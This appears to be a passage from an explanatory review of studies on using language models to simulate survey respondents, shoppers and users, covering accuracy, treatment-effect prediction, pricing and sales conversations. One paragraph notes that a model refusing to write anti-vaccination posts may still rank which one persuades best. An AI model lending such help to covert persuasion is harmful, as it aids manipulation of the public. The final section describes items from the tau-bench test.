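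Rearranging the information can help a little. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite the Columbia questionnaires as profiles with sections on background, decision-making and preferences. For 100 people, the profiles were about 1.2 points more accurate than the raw answers. The gain was largest on questions about prices, and most of it came from the preferences section, which included people's budgets and what they had said they would pay for products. Deeper inferences about a person's character did not measurably improve accuracy. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) likewise attributes the limit on accuracy more to the difficulty of identifying which earlier answers matter for a new question than to the amount of data.

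### Answers that fit together

A simulation can get the share of people who give each answer right and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of the tea company's customers drink tea every day, half would pay extra for a premium brand, and 40 percent fit both descriptions. If a simulation matches both halves but picks each answer independently, only 25 percent of its customers would fit both, and the company would underestimate its best market by more than a third.

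Simulated respondents' answers can also be too strongly correlated. In Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, the average correlation between two survey questions was 0.36, compared with 0.12 among real people, because the simulated respondents' views followed their politics too closely. Giving the model interviews and survey answers lowered the correlation to 0.21.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure whether a simulated sample contains people like the real ones. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a point and find the nearest simulated point. Their score is

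coverage gap = D(people to simulated people) / D(people to other people)

where D is the distance within which 95 percent of people have their nearest match. A score of 1 is what a second human sample would get. On American data from an international values survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew every answer independently, in the right proportions, scored 1.16, and one that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04.

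Both programs had an advantage because they used the real answers of the people in the test. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the language models' proportions to match the human ones, the models scored 1.13 to 1.15, slightly better than the independent draws. So wrong proportions accounted for much of the problem, but the models still captured the correlations between answers less well than a fairly simple statistical method did. Giving some models a respondent's full answer history, or using stronger models, also helped, but never enough to beat the program that reproduced the correlations.

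Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, train two language models. One estimates how many people choose each option, and the other fills in whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. They then weight the completed questionnaires, without changing any answers, so that the totals match the first model's estimates.

Suppose the second model produces 100 tea customers, and the first model estimates that half drink tea daily and half would pay extra. The weighting would work like this:

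| Simulated customer | Before weighting | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks daily and would pay extra | 50 | 0.69 | 34.5 |
| Drinks daily only | 10 | 1.55 | 15.5 |
| Would pay extra only | 20 | 0.77 | 15.5 |
| Neither | 20 | 1.73 | 34.5 |

Both totals are now 50, and 34.5 percent do both, which is much closer than 25 to the true figure of 40. The remaining error comes from the second model's estimate of how the two answers are related.

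Huang and colleagues tested the method on a European survey of personal values, using questions that the models had not seen in training. They mainly compared Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how strongly answers to related questions go together, which is usually between 0 and 1. Alpha differed from the human value by 0.36 on average for a model that answered each question separately, and by 0.08 for the combined method. The two were equally accurate on single questions. The researchers trained the method on complete questionnaires from 28,268 real people, but when they used only 1,000, the error was 0.07 on a smaller test.

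## Can simulations predict how people will respond to a message or a policy?

Language models can often predict which of several messages will change people's survey answers most, though they tend to get the size of the change wrong. They predict people's later behavior less reliably. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which Americans read a short text and then answer questions, which is very different from living under a new law.

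### Errors that cancel out

A simulation can be wrong about how people answer and still predict a treatment effect correctly. In the tax office's experiment, the line about neighbors raised the share of people who promised to pay from 57 to 62 percent. Suppose simulated taxpayers are more conscientious than real ones, and the share rises from 69 to 74 percent. Both figures are 12 points too high, but the difference is still 5 points. In general,

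simulated effect = real effect + (error with the line − error without it)

so an error that is the same in both groups disappears. The opposite can also happen, as in the last row of this table.

| | With the line | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real taxpayers | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| Simulation that is 12 points too high | 74% | 69% | 5 points |
| Simulation that is within 2 points | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

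Anyone who checked these simulations against a poll would prefer the one within 2 points of the result, but that simulation would lead the office to drop a line that works.

Similarly, the first Columbia twins reproduced only about half of the treatment effects in 11 behavioral economics experiments, despite their high accuracy score (Gui and Toubia, 2023, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*).

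### Seventy American experiments

The best evidence in favor of simulated experiments is a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2026. It covers 70 survey experiments, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants in nationally representative American samples. All the experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers set out their plans in advance, which left them less room to pick flattering results.

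For each experiment, GPT-4 estimated how a varied set of hypothetical Americans would answer after reading the text given to each group of participants. The predicted effect was the difference between the average estimates for two groups.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including for unpublished studies and for several open-weight models. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with nearly the same number of effects, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. If real and predicted effects both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means the model identifies the larger of two randomly chosen effects 82 percent of the time.

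A team comparing drafts of one letter shouldn't expect to do that well. The 469 effects come from studies on many subjects, and some treatments are much stronger than others. Drafts of the same letter usually differ less in their effects, so a small error can put them in the wrong order. Megastudies, which are experiments that test many interventions against the same outcome, are a better guide. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 of these, with 606 effects, and found lower correlations.

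People find megastudies hard to predict too. GPT-4 did about as well on them as the combined forecasts of experts, and it also matched combined human forecasts on the 70 survey experiments. Averaging the model's predictions with people's forecasts gave more accurate results than either alone, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier test on a single large experiment. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The high correlations for both GPT-4 and the experts suggest that this experiment was fairly easy to predict.

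GPT-4 did reasonably well across demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for White and Republican samples. This is compatible with Shor and colleagues' finding that models describe Republicans' opinions less accurately than Democrats'. A model can misjudge a group's opinions and still correctly predict how a message changes them, as with the overly conscientious taxpayers.

Its main failing was that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies with worse results, including overestimates of 2 to 10 times and wrong directions for 10 to 32 percent of significant effects. One plausible reason for the overestimates is that a model processes every word of a message, while many survey participants only skim it.

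### Using a ranking when the sizes are wrong

Inflated effects are most harmful when researchers use them to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose GPT-4 predicts that the line about neighbors will raise promised payments by 10 points, twice the real effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect, the tax office needs about 370 people per letter. Halving the effect quadruples the number needed, so detecting the real 5-point effect takes about 1,500 people per letter. With only 370, the office would miss the effect about 7 times in 10 and might conclude that the line doesn't work.

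The right correction depends on the outcome being predicted, so halving every prediction won't always work. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports a test on the Upworthy archive, a record of thousands of experiments that compared headlines by how often readers clicked on them. GPT-4o-mini predicted a typical user's click rate for each headline, and its predictions recovered only 39 percent of the real effect. Halving them would have left less than 20 percent. Correcting them required multiplying by about 2.6 (1/0.39), a number that a company can learn only from real experiments of the same kind.

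A good ranking is still useful for deciding what to test. If the tax office has 40 draft letters and money to try five, it can run an experiment with real taxpayers on the five with the largest predicted effects. It may miss some good letters this way, but it will choose which letter to send based on how real taxpayers respond. It may also be able to use the simulated answers when it analyzes the experiment. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when this makes the estimate more precise.

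Predictions are less reliable when the office wants to send different letters to different people. It then needs to predict interactions, which are effects that vary with another factor, as when a line persuades homeowners but not renters. When Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, the model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. Interactions are often hard to replicate with people too.

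The ability to rank messages also helps people who want to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write an anti-vaccination post but still help someone choose the most effective one from a list.

### Training on past experiments

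Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve such predictions by fine-tuning models on past experiments. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, all from a US program that runs social scientists' studies on nationally representative samples. The training examples included the text each participant had read before answering. The team trained two small open models on 170 experiments and tested them on the other 40.

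The table shows results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The distance is how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of human answers in the same condition.

| | Distance from human answers | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
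| Qwen after fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Human answers, resampled | 0.125 | – |

Fine-tuning reduced Qwen's distance from the human answers by 26 percent, to 13 percent below GPT-4o's. The 26 percent reduction is less impressive than it sounds because the original model did no better than an even spread of answers. On a scale from the even spread (0 percent) to resampled human answers (100 percent), GPT-4o reached 37 percent and the fine-tuned model reached 67 percent, which is a good result for a model with 14 billion parameters.

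But individual accuracy fell, because a model that reproduces the full variety of answers will often assign an unusual answer to the wrong person. Another training method, which contrasted different people's answers to the same question, raised individual accuracy to 74.0 percent but left a distance of 0.181.

The gains were larger when the model was trained on part of the same experiment. Kolluri and colleagues trained a Llama model on three-quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest, much as a campaign might try to predict responses to a new message from responses to messages it has already tested. The distance fell by 71 percent. But messages often barely change people's answers, and in those cases a model can score well by repeating the answers to the other messages. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model can distinguish effective messages from ineffective ones.

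*Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model to predict behavior from task descriptions can also teach it accidental patterns. The model may then predict poorly in new experimental conditions, or even predict the opposite of the real relationship.

More realistic simulated answers don't always produce more accurate estimates of an intervention's effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this with a climate change experiment that had 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. Li and Ji had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answer as each participant, then tried to improve the prompts.

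A prompt that included examples of how similar people had answered made all three models more accurate at predicting individual answers. But it made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, Claude's error for the effects on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt that asked the models to reason from a psychological theory about values and norms made the predicted effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations, although its results for individual answers were mixed. A team that could check predictions only against ordinary survey answers would have picked the prompt with examples.

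### When one change implies others

Gui and Toubia object, more basically, that a simulated experiment may not be a fair comparison. In a real experiment, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. In a simulated one, the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and it may fill in different things for different treatments.

They demonstrated this with 40 supermarket products. For each, they tried 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in missing details about the situation. At higher prices, the model filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a longer time until the product expired.

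These are reasonable guesses about real stores, because a store that charges more for one product often charges more for others. But a company that wants to know what will happen if it raises its price needs everything else to stay the same. In the notation of causal inference, it wants

P(purchase | do(price))

which is the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price. The model may instead estimate P(purchase | price), the probability when the price merely happens to be at that level.

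Simulated customers can respond so differently from real ones that the results are useless. Gui and Toubia asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether they would buy products at various prices, and fewer said yes as the price rose. Simulated customers' purchases of the same products first rose with the price and then fell, even when free products were excluded.

The tax office could run into the same problem. If a letter says that most of the neighbors have paid, the model may infer that the recipient lives in an honest town, where people were likely to pay anyway. Part of the simulated effect would then come from that inference rather than from the letter's persuasiveness.

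Specifying more details leaves the model less to invent. Giving the simulated customers demographics improved the results but didn't solve the problem. When Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price, but the prompt had made it seem important. In another test, as the researchers increased the number of traits in each persona from 14 to 30, the error fell and then rose.

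They recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is random, give its range and say that the customer sees only one price. In the November 2025 revision of the paper, this prompt improved the results of every GPT model they tested, by 1 percent to more than 60 percent.

For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the share of people who would buy fell from 53 points to 40. Both errors are very large, since a program that always answered 50 percent could never be off by more than 50 points. Some of the improvement may come from a change of role, because the original prompt described the model as a customer and the revised one described it as an expert in predicting customer behavior.

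Fine-tuning on real answers helped much more. For product types the model had not seen in training, the error fell to 13 points with the original prompt and to 11 when both training and testing used the revised one. The explanation of the experiment mattered more when the training data also included irrelevant records of Amazon purchases, which raised the error to 23 points with the original prompt but only to 12 with the revised one.

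Gui and Toubia argue that better models alone can't remove the problem. If the same prompt could mean either of two questions with different correct answers, a model that answers one correctly must get the other wrong. This is logically true, but it matters less in practice if nearly everyone who writes such a prompt means the same question. A capable model could learn to assume that a researcher asking about a price wants to know the effect of changing it. Even so, stating the intended question in the prompt takes little effort.

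### From survey answers to public policy

A government planning a carbon tax needs to know whether people will drive less, which is harder to predict than whether they will say they support the tax. Li and Ji's climate experiment measured both attitudes and action. The three language models predicted individuals' answers almost as accurately as two simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points against 23 to 24. But the models' errors in predicting treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions', at around 9 points against 4. The regressions had learned from real participants' answers, which a government wouldn't have without running its own experiment.

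The models did worst at predicting environmental action. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 with the prompt about values and norms. The model therefore seems to have inferred part of the simulated people's behavior from their attitudes.

Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions so that they argued against climate action. GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as expected, but its predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that behavior usually changes less than attitudes made its predictions for action more accurate for one intervention, made little difference for another and made them much worse for the third. All three models in the study are small and now fairly old, so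 current ones may do better.

Results are somewhat better for predicting behavior in field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78 percent accuracy. However, these studies were published, so its training data may have included some of the results. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that accuracy was lower for studies on gender and for those outside Western countries.

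Predictions for other countries are also harder to check. All the experiments in SocSci210 and in the main *Nature* archive are American. In Li and Ji's data, the models did not consistently predict effects best in the countries where they gave the most realistic answers. The correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the predicted effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries ranked in the top ten on both measures, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

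Some of this disagreement may come from noise in the human data. The control group, which received no intervention, had only about 82 people per country. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, each country's control average has a standard error of nearly 3 points. This makes the effects measured in people too uncertain to rank countries precisely. But Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, one in 12 countries and one in 27.

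The 62-country experiment measured support for climate policies among its outcomes, so it is a partial test of simulated citizens. GPT-4o-mini and the other two models predicted policy support more accurately than they predicted action. Such a simulation might help a legislator decide how to explain a bill, or at least choose which explanations to test on real voters.

Survey experiments can't check predictions about the effects of a law itself, because their participants haven't lived under it. In the first week of a carbon tax, people have only heard about it. A year later they have paid it, perhaps received a rebate, listened to its opponents and talked to neighbors who bought electric cars. A simulated citizen who reads one paragraph about the tax hasn't done any of this either.

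To test simulations properly, researchers would have to publish the predictions before a law takes effect, then compare them with what people do over the following years, ideally using similar places without the law as a comparison. None of the studies above did this. Testing simulations on older laws would be quicker, but the model's training data may include the outcomes of those laws.

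## Do simulated customers predict what people buy?

Simulated customers are fairly good at ranking products by how willing people say they are to buy them, but much worse at estimating how many units will sell at a given price. In the most direct test against real payments, they also kept expressing interest when many real customers lost it.

These are tests of three different things. Suppose the tea company shows its green tea to 100 people and 60 say they would probably buy it, which is called stated purchase intent. Perhaps 30 of them would pay $2.50 or more, where the highest price a person would accept is their willingness to pay. Once the tea is in stores, only 5 of the 100 might buy it in the first month, because the others forget about it, find something cheaper or shop elsewhere. A simulation that correctly predicts stated intent may still be wrong about willingness to pay and actual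 purchases.

### What people say they would buy

The best-known study of purchase intent, by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, is *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). It used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal-care products. Each survey showed one idea to 150 to 400 people and asked how likely they were to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

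When the researchers asked language models for a numerical rating, the models nearly always answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. So the researchers had the models reply in free text and converted each reply into a rating, a method they call semantic similarity rating.

One example reply in the paper starts with "I'd probably buy it" and then praises the product's convenience and price. An embedding model turns this reply and five reference statements, one for each rating, into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. A program then calculates how similar the reply is to each statement. The statements and numbers in this table are invented.

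| Rating | Reference statement | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I definitely wouldn't buy it | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | I probably wouldn't buy it | 0.54 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 3 | I might or might not buy it | 0.58 | 0.06 | 15% |
| 4 | I'd likely buy it | 0.70 | 0.18 | 45% |
| 5 | I'd definitely buy it | 0.66 | 0.14 | 35% |

Each probability is the value in the fourth column divided by the column's total, 0.40. The reply therefore counts mostly as a 4 or a 5, with an average of 4.1. All sentences about buying something resemble each other, so without subtracting the lowest similarity, every rating would get a probability between 17 and 23 percent. Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

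The study compared the method with asking the model directly for a number and with having the model rate its own written reply. The "90 percent" quoted in articles about the study is the ranking score. The distribution score is 1 when the simulated and real ratings have the same distribution.

| Method | Ranking, GPT-4o | Ranking, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Distribution, GPT-4o | Distribution, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
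|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 82% | 80% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Text, then the model rates it | 85% | 92% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Text, then semantic similarity | 90% | 91% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The 90 percent measures how close the simulation came to a second panel of real people, not the share of answers or products it got right. To estimate a ceiling, the team repeatedly split each survey's participants into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The simulation's correlation with one half was 90 percent as high as the other half's, so it ranked the products nearly as well as a second panel of 75 to 200 people would have. That is useful, but such a panel has sampling error of its own, and a simulation that reproduced every product's true average would score above 100 percent. With GPT-4o, the correlation between the real and simulated average ratings of the 57 products was 0.72.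 If both sets of averages follow a bell curve, the simulation would match the survey on which of two products is more popular 76 percent of the time.

In one test, asking GPT-4o for a number also worked better than the table suggests. When the model received the product idea as text instead of an image, its direct numbers had a ranking score of 90 percent, compared with 83 percent for semantic similarity. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) likewise found that a model's own ratings were more accurate than ratings based on semantic similarity, though it recommends semantic similarity for confirmatory studies so that the same model doesn't both write and grade the answer. A company that only needs to rank ideas may find direct numbers good enough.

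Semantic similarity has a clearer advantage in reproducing the distribution of ratings, but a realistic distribution doesn't mean a simulation can distinguish good products from bad ones. When Maier and colleagues removed all the personal details from the Gemini prompts, the distribution score rose to 0.91, while the ranking score fell from 92 percent to 50 percent with the best set of reference statements. The real averages were all close to 4.0, so a simulation could match most of the distributions by giving every product the same favorable ratings. When the prompts included personal details, the simulated averages varied about three times as much as the real ones, so a company should trust the ranking more than the size of the gaps between products.

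Maier and colleagues work for PyMC Labs, which could sell the method to clients, and Colgate-Palmolive, which could save money on surveys if it works. They published their code, but they adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. They also suspect it works for products such as toothpaste because people discuss them so much online. The products were only ideas, so the study can't show whether anyone would have bought them.

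### What people would pay

Market researchers often estimate willingness to pay with conjoint analysis, which asks people to choose between products with different features and prices. A statistical model then works out how much each feature and each dollar affects the choice. For the tea company, the result might be

appeal = 0.6 × organic − 1.2 × price

where "organic" is 1 for an organic tea and 0 for any other. Being organic adds as much appeal as a price cut of 0.6/1.2, or 50 cents, which is the average willingness to pay for that feature.

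James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe simulated customers with an early GPT model in 2023. Lee (2026) reports in *TwinStore* that their simulation reproduced human panels' estimates of willingness to pay. Other early results were less encouraging. Goli and Singh found in 2024 that GPT-4 was more impatient than people when choosing between money now and more money later, which would matter for anyone pricing an annual subscription. In Gui and Toubia's experiments, simulated customers sometimes bought more when the price was higher.

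*LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated willingness to pay leads to good prices. The method treats the simulated customers as the whole market and picks the price that would earn the most from them. If a tea costs $1 to make and four simulated customers would pay $2, $2.50, $3 and $5, the best price is $2.50. Three of them would buy, for a total profit of $4.50, and every other price earns $4 or less.

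The real data came from auctions in the Philippines, where people bid for improved versions of a cocoa product under rules that rewarded honest bids. Prices based on simulated bids earned more than prices based on random numbers from the same range. This advantage was less reliable when the product was expensive to make, because the price then had to be very precise. In those cases, prices based on a few real bids did better than prices based on simulated ones.

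The simulation's bids were only slightly closer to those of the person it was imitating than to those of a randomly chosen person, with average errors of 22.4 and 23.1 pesos. Most of its advantage came from producing numbers ending in 0 or 5, as people do. This helps with pricing because if many people have a limit of exactly 100 pesos, a price of 101 loses all of them.

### From simulated demand to decisions

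A store deciding how much to stock needs to know how much demand varies as well as its average. Suppose a bottle of tea costs 20 cents and sells for $2, and unsold bottles are worthless. Running out loses $1.80 per missed sale, while each leftover bottle loses only 20 cents. The store should stock enough to meet demand in a fraction of weeks equal to

cost of running out / (cost of running out + cost of a leftover) = 1.80 / 2.00 = 90 percent

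If weekly demand follows a bell curve with an average of 1,000 bottles and a standard deviation of 300, a store that wants to run out in only a tenth of weeks needs to stock 1,384 bottles. A simulation with the right average but a standard deviation of 100 would lead the store to stock 1,128, and it would run out in about a third of weeks.

Language models tend to make this kind of error. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) had 11 models, all now old, repeat nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much to order or bid. The best models reproduced the main findings of seven experiments, but the distribution of answers from all 11 models differed noticeably from that of people. For one of the stronger models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, differences in spread accounted for more than 70 percent of the mismatch in four of the experiments.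 In one stocking task, people's orders varied widely, while those of even the strongest models clustered around a few numbers.

No model fully reproduced the buying experiment, in which four people decide in turn whether to order a product and each order makes the next person wait longer. Some of them may know whether the product is good, so a longer wait suggests that it is.

The models tended to respond correctly to either a long wait or a short one, but not both. When the simulated customers were told that others might be informed, Qwen-32B's willingness to buy after a three-week wait rose from 1 to 51 percent, as it should, but it still bought nearly every time when the wait was short. GPT-4's purchases after a short wait correctly fell from 100 to 12 percent, but it didn't treat a long wait as a good sign. A company using either model to predict how a product's popularity affects sales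 would get part of the answer badly wrong.

A simulation can still lead to a good decision when its distribution of answers is inaccurate. Baek and colleagues also had models simulate how 600 Japanese people ranked ten kinds of sushi, then used the simulated rankings to choose menus. These menus were consistently better than those based on random rankings, even though the random rankings were closer to the real ones by a standard statistical measure. But only some versions of the simulation did better than asking 15 real people.

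Baek and colleagues tested stocking decisions using weekly sales of 300 kinds of trousers from the fashion retailer H&M. They gave the models sales figures for 100 other products and asked for the average and spread of demand for each new product. On average, the resulting decisions were no better than those based on the combined sales pattern of all 300 products. They were substantially better under the least favorable assumptions about the costs of running out and overstocking, so the simulation may be more useful for avoiding very bad decisions than for improving typical ones.

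Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, used H&M's online sales to test simulated responses to price. GPT-5-mini played 50 types of customer and estimated the chance that each would buy a pair of trousers at various prices. In their example, it estimated that a frequent buyer of trousers had a 95 percent chance of buying a pair of jeans at $11.99 and 64 percent at $19.99. These estimates are far too high for one item in an online store, but they could still be useful if they correctly rank prices and products by how likely customers are to buy.

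Huang and Wang therefore used real sales of 60 products to estimate how many customers of each type saw a product and how many would never buy it. In a second version of the model, they also corrected the simulated probabilities with

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

where a lowers or raises all the probabilities and b changes how far apart they are. On 40 other products, the corrected simulation's predictions of daily sales were off by 1.38 items on average. Without this correction, the error was 1.44, the same as for a simpler model that used the products' descriptions and images but no simulated answers. So the simulation contributed something, but only a little, and only after a correction based on sales.

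The corrected simulation needed only about 73 sales observations to find prices that earned more than 90 percent of the maximum revenue. But Huang and Wang calculated that maximum with a model of the same kind, since nobody knows what H&M would have sold at other prices. The result shows that the method can learn quickly from a market that fits its assumptions, but not that a real store would earn more.

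Huang and colleagues, whose method simulates whole questionnaires, show how much money a company could lose by relying on an uncorrected simulation. They estimated demand from a Chinese survey that asked how often people bought small treats and what they had last paid. At 300 yuan, about $43, an untuned model predicted 1.197 purchases per person per month, against 0.317 in the survey. A company that used the model's prediction to stock a month's supply for 1,000 customers would have 880 items left over. If each item cost the company 150 yuan, it would lose about 84,000 yuan instead of making 48,000 with the right stock. The fine-tuned method avoided overstocking, but the test included only 97 people, and its lead over the next-best method could be due to chance.

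### Receipts and payments

Lee, who developed the TwinStore platform and so has a stake in the result, provides the most favorable evidence on actual purchases. In TwinStore, a simulated shopper plans a trip, walks through a virtual supermarket and looks at images of the shelves. A model rates how tempting a product looks, and a random draw based on the rating determines whether the shopper buys it.

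Lee tuned the system on receipts from an American supermarket and tested it on 150 other households over 14 weeks. Given each household's characteristics and usual products, the simulated shoppers predicted purchases slightly better than a list of the store's best-sellers did. The mix of product categories in their baskets differed from the real mix by 0.017 to 0.018 on a standard measure of distance. But the mix in the households' own earlier shopping was closer, at 0.012, so for a store that hasn't changed, old receipts predict this mix better than the simulation does.

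These simulations are meant to test changes, but the evidence that they can do so is weaker. When prices rose 10 percent, simulated sales fell by about 8 to 16 percent, while the studies Lee used for comparison imply a fall of 7 to 26 percent. Those studies covered other retailers, and their range is so wide that a fairly inaccurate simulation could fall within it. Lee also took the size of each shopping trip from real receipts, so the test covers what people buy once they have decided to shop, but not whether they buy anything at all.

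*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child, could decide not to buy. Payment records show that 793 of them paid.

Chen took 374 of these conversations and, at up to three points in each, gave a language model the parent's profile and the real conversation so far. The model wrote the parent's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages as resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding, on a scale from 0 to 4. Because both messages followed the same conversation, earlier mistakes by the simulator couldn't affect the comparison.

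The simulated messages showed more interest than the real ones, by an average of 0.40 points for parents who never paid and 0.09 points for those who did. Among the non-payers, 25 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Deliberation (the "considering" stage) appeared in 22 percent of the real messages and 40 percent of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote only "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price. The share of messages that showed an imminent purchase was 4.3 percent in both sets.

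Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average for buyers. Simulated buyers were too interested early in the conversation (by 0.20 points) and midway through (by 0.28), and not interested enough near the end (by 0.20).

The gap between buyers and non-buyers is also weaker evidence against the simulator than it seems, because even a perfect simulator could produce one. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One is about to write "Busy" and never pay, and the other is about to ask the price and then pay. A perfect simulator couldn't distinguish them, so it would produce each reply half the time for both parents. It would seem too interested for the non-buyer and not interested enough for the buyer, even though it produced each reply at the right rate overall.

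To correct the error, Chen told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or evasive. On average, the simulated parents went from 0.24 points too interested to 0.04 points not interested enough. Simulated non-buyers were still slightly too interested and buyers were now too reluctant, so Chen argues that the instruction mostly moved the error from one group to the other. But an unbiased simulator would show the same pattern, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks.

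The comparison of sales tactics doesn't have this problem, because it combines buyers and non-buyers. It covers 595 of the simulated messages, all with the original prompt.

| What the sales agent had just done | Messages | Resisting: real | Resisting: simulated | Deliberating: real | Deliberating: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 85 | 11% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Built rapport | 19 | 21% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
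| Pitched the service | 161 | 12% | 6% | 45% | 75% |
| Pushed to close the sale | 169 | 19% | 11% | 41% | 52% |
| Answered an objection | 94 | 32% | 30% | 27% | 44% |
| Reassured the customer | 67 | 40% | 30% | 13% | 15% |

After a pitch, real parents deliberated 45 percent of the time and simulated parents 75 percent, a difference far too large to be chance. Simulated parents also resisted less than real ones after a push to close the sale, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and one such result among the table's twelve comparisons could easily be chance. However, simulated parents resisted less after all six tactics.

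The study covers one service in one country, where parents may refuse politely and indirectly. No person checked the models' classifications. A DeepSeek simulator and a DeepSeek classifier each produced a similar gap between buyers and non-buyers. The title is broader than the test, because Chen compared single messages and never let a simulated customer end a conversation.

Errors like the one after a pitch are worse than noise because they depend on the sales tactic, so they don't average out over many conversations. Among real parents, pitching and pushing to close led to deliberation about equally often (45 and 41 percent), but among simulated parents, pitching did so much more often (75 and 52 percent). A company comparing the two tactics in simulation would see a large advantage for pitching. The real percentages don't prove that the tactics work equally well, since the agent may have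 used them at different stages of a sale. But a sales agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to pitch more often than real customers' reactions justify.

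## Do simulated users test AI assistants as people would?

Simulated users are usually easier to serve than real people. They give more information at once, complain less and rate the assistant more highly, so an assistant tested only on them tends to look better than it is. This matters beyond sales because developers also use simulated users to test assistants for customer service, programming and medical diagnosis.

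Testers can check an assistant's answers to single questions against a list of correct answers, but to test it in conversation they need someone to reply to it, because each message depends on the previous one. Replaying a recorded customer's messages doesn't work, because if the assistant asks for an order number where the original one asked for an email address, the customer's next message no longer fits. A simulated user can respond to whatever the assistant writes. It can also repeat a conversation with no memory of the last attempt, so testers can measure how consistent the assistant is.

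### A customer called Mei Davis

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service assistants. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The simulated customers cost about 23 cents per shop conversation. GPT-4o, the best assistant at the time, solved about 61 percent of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was below 25 percent.

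In one task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

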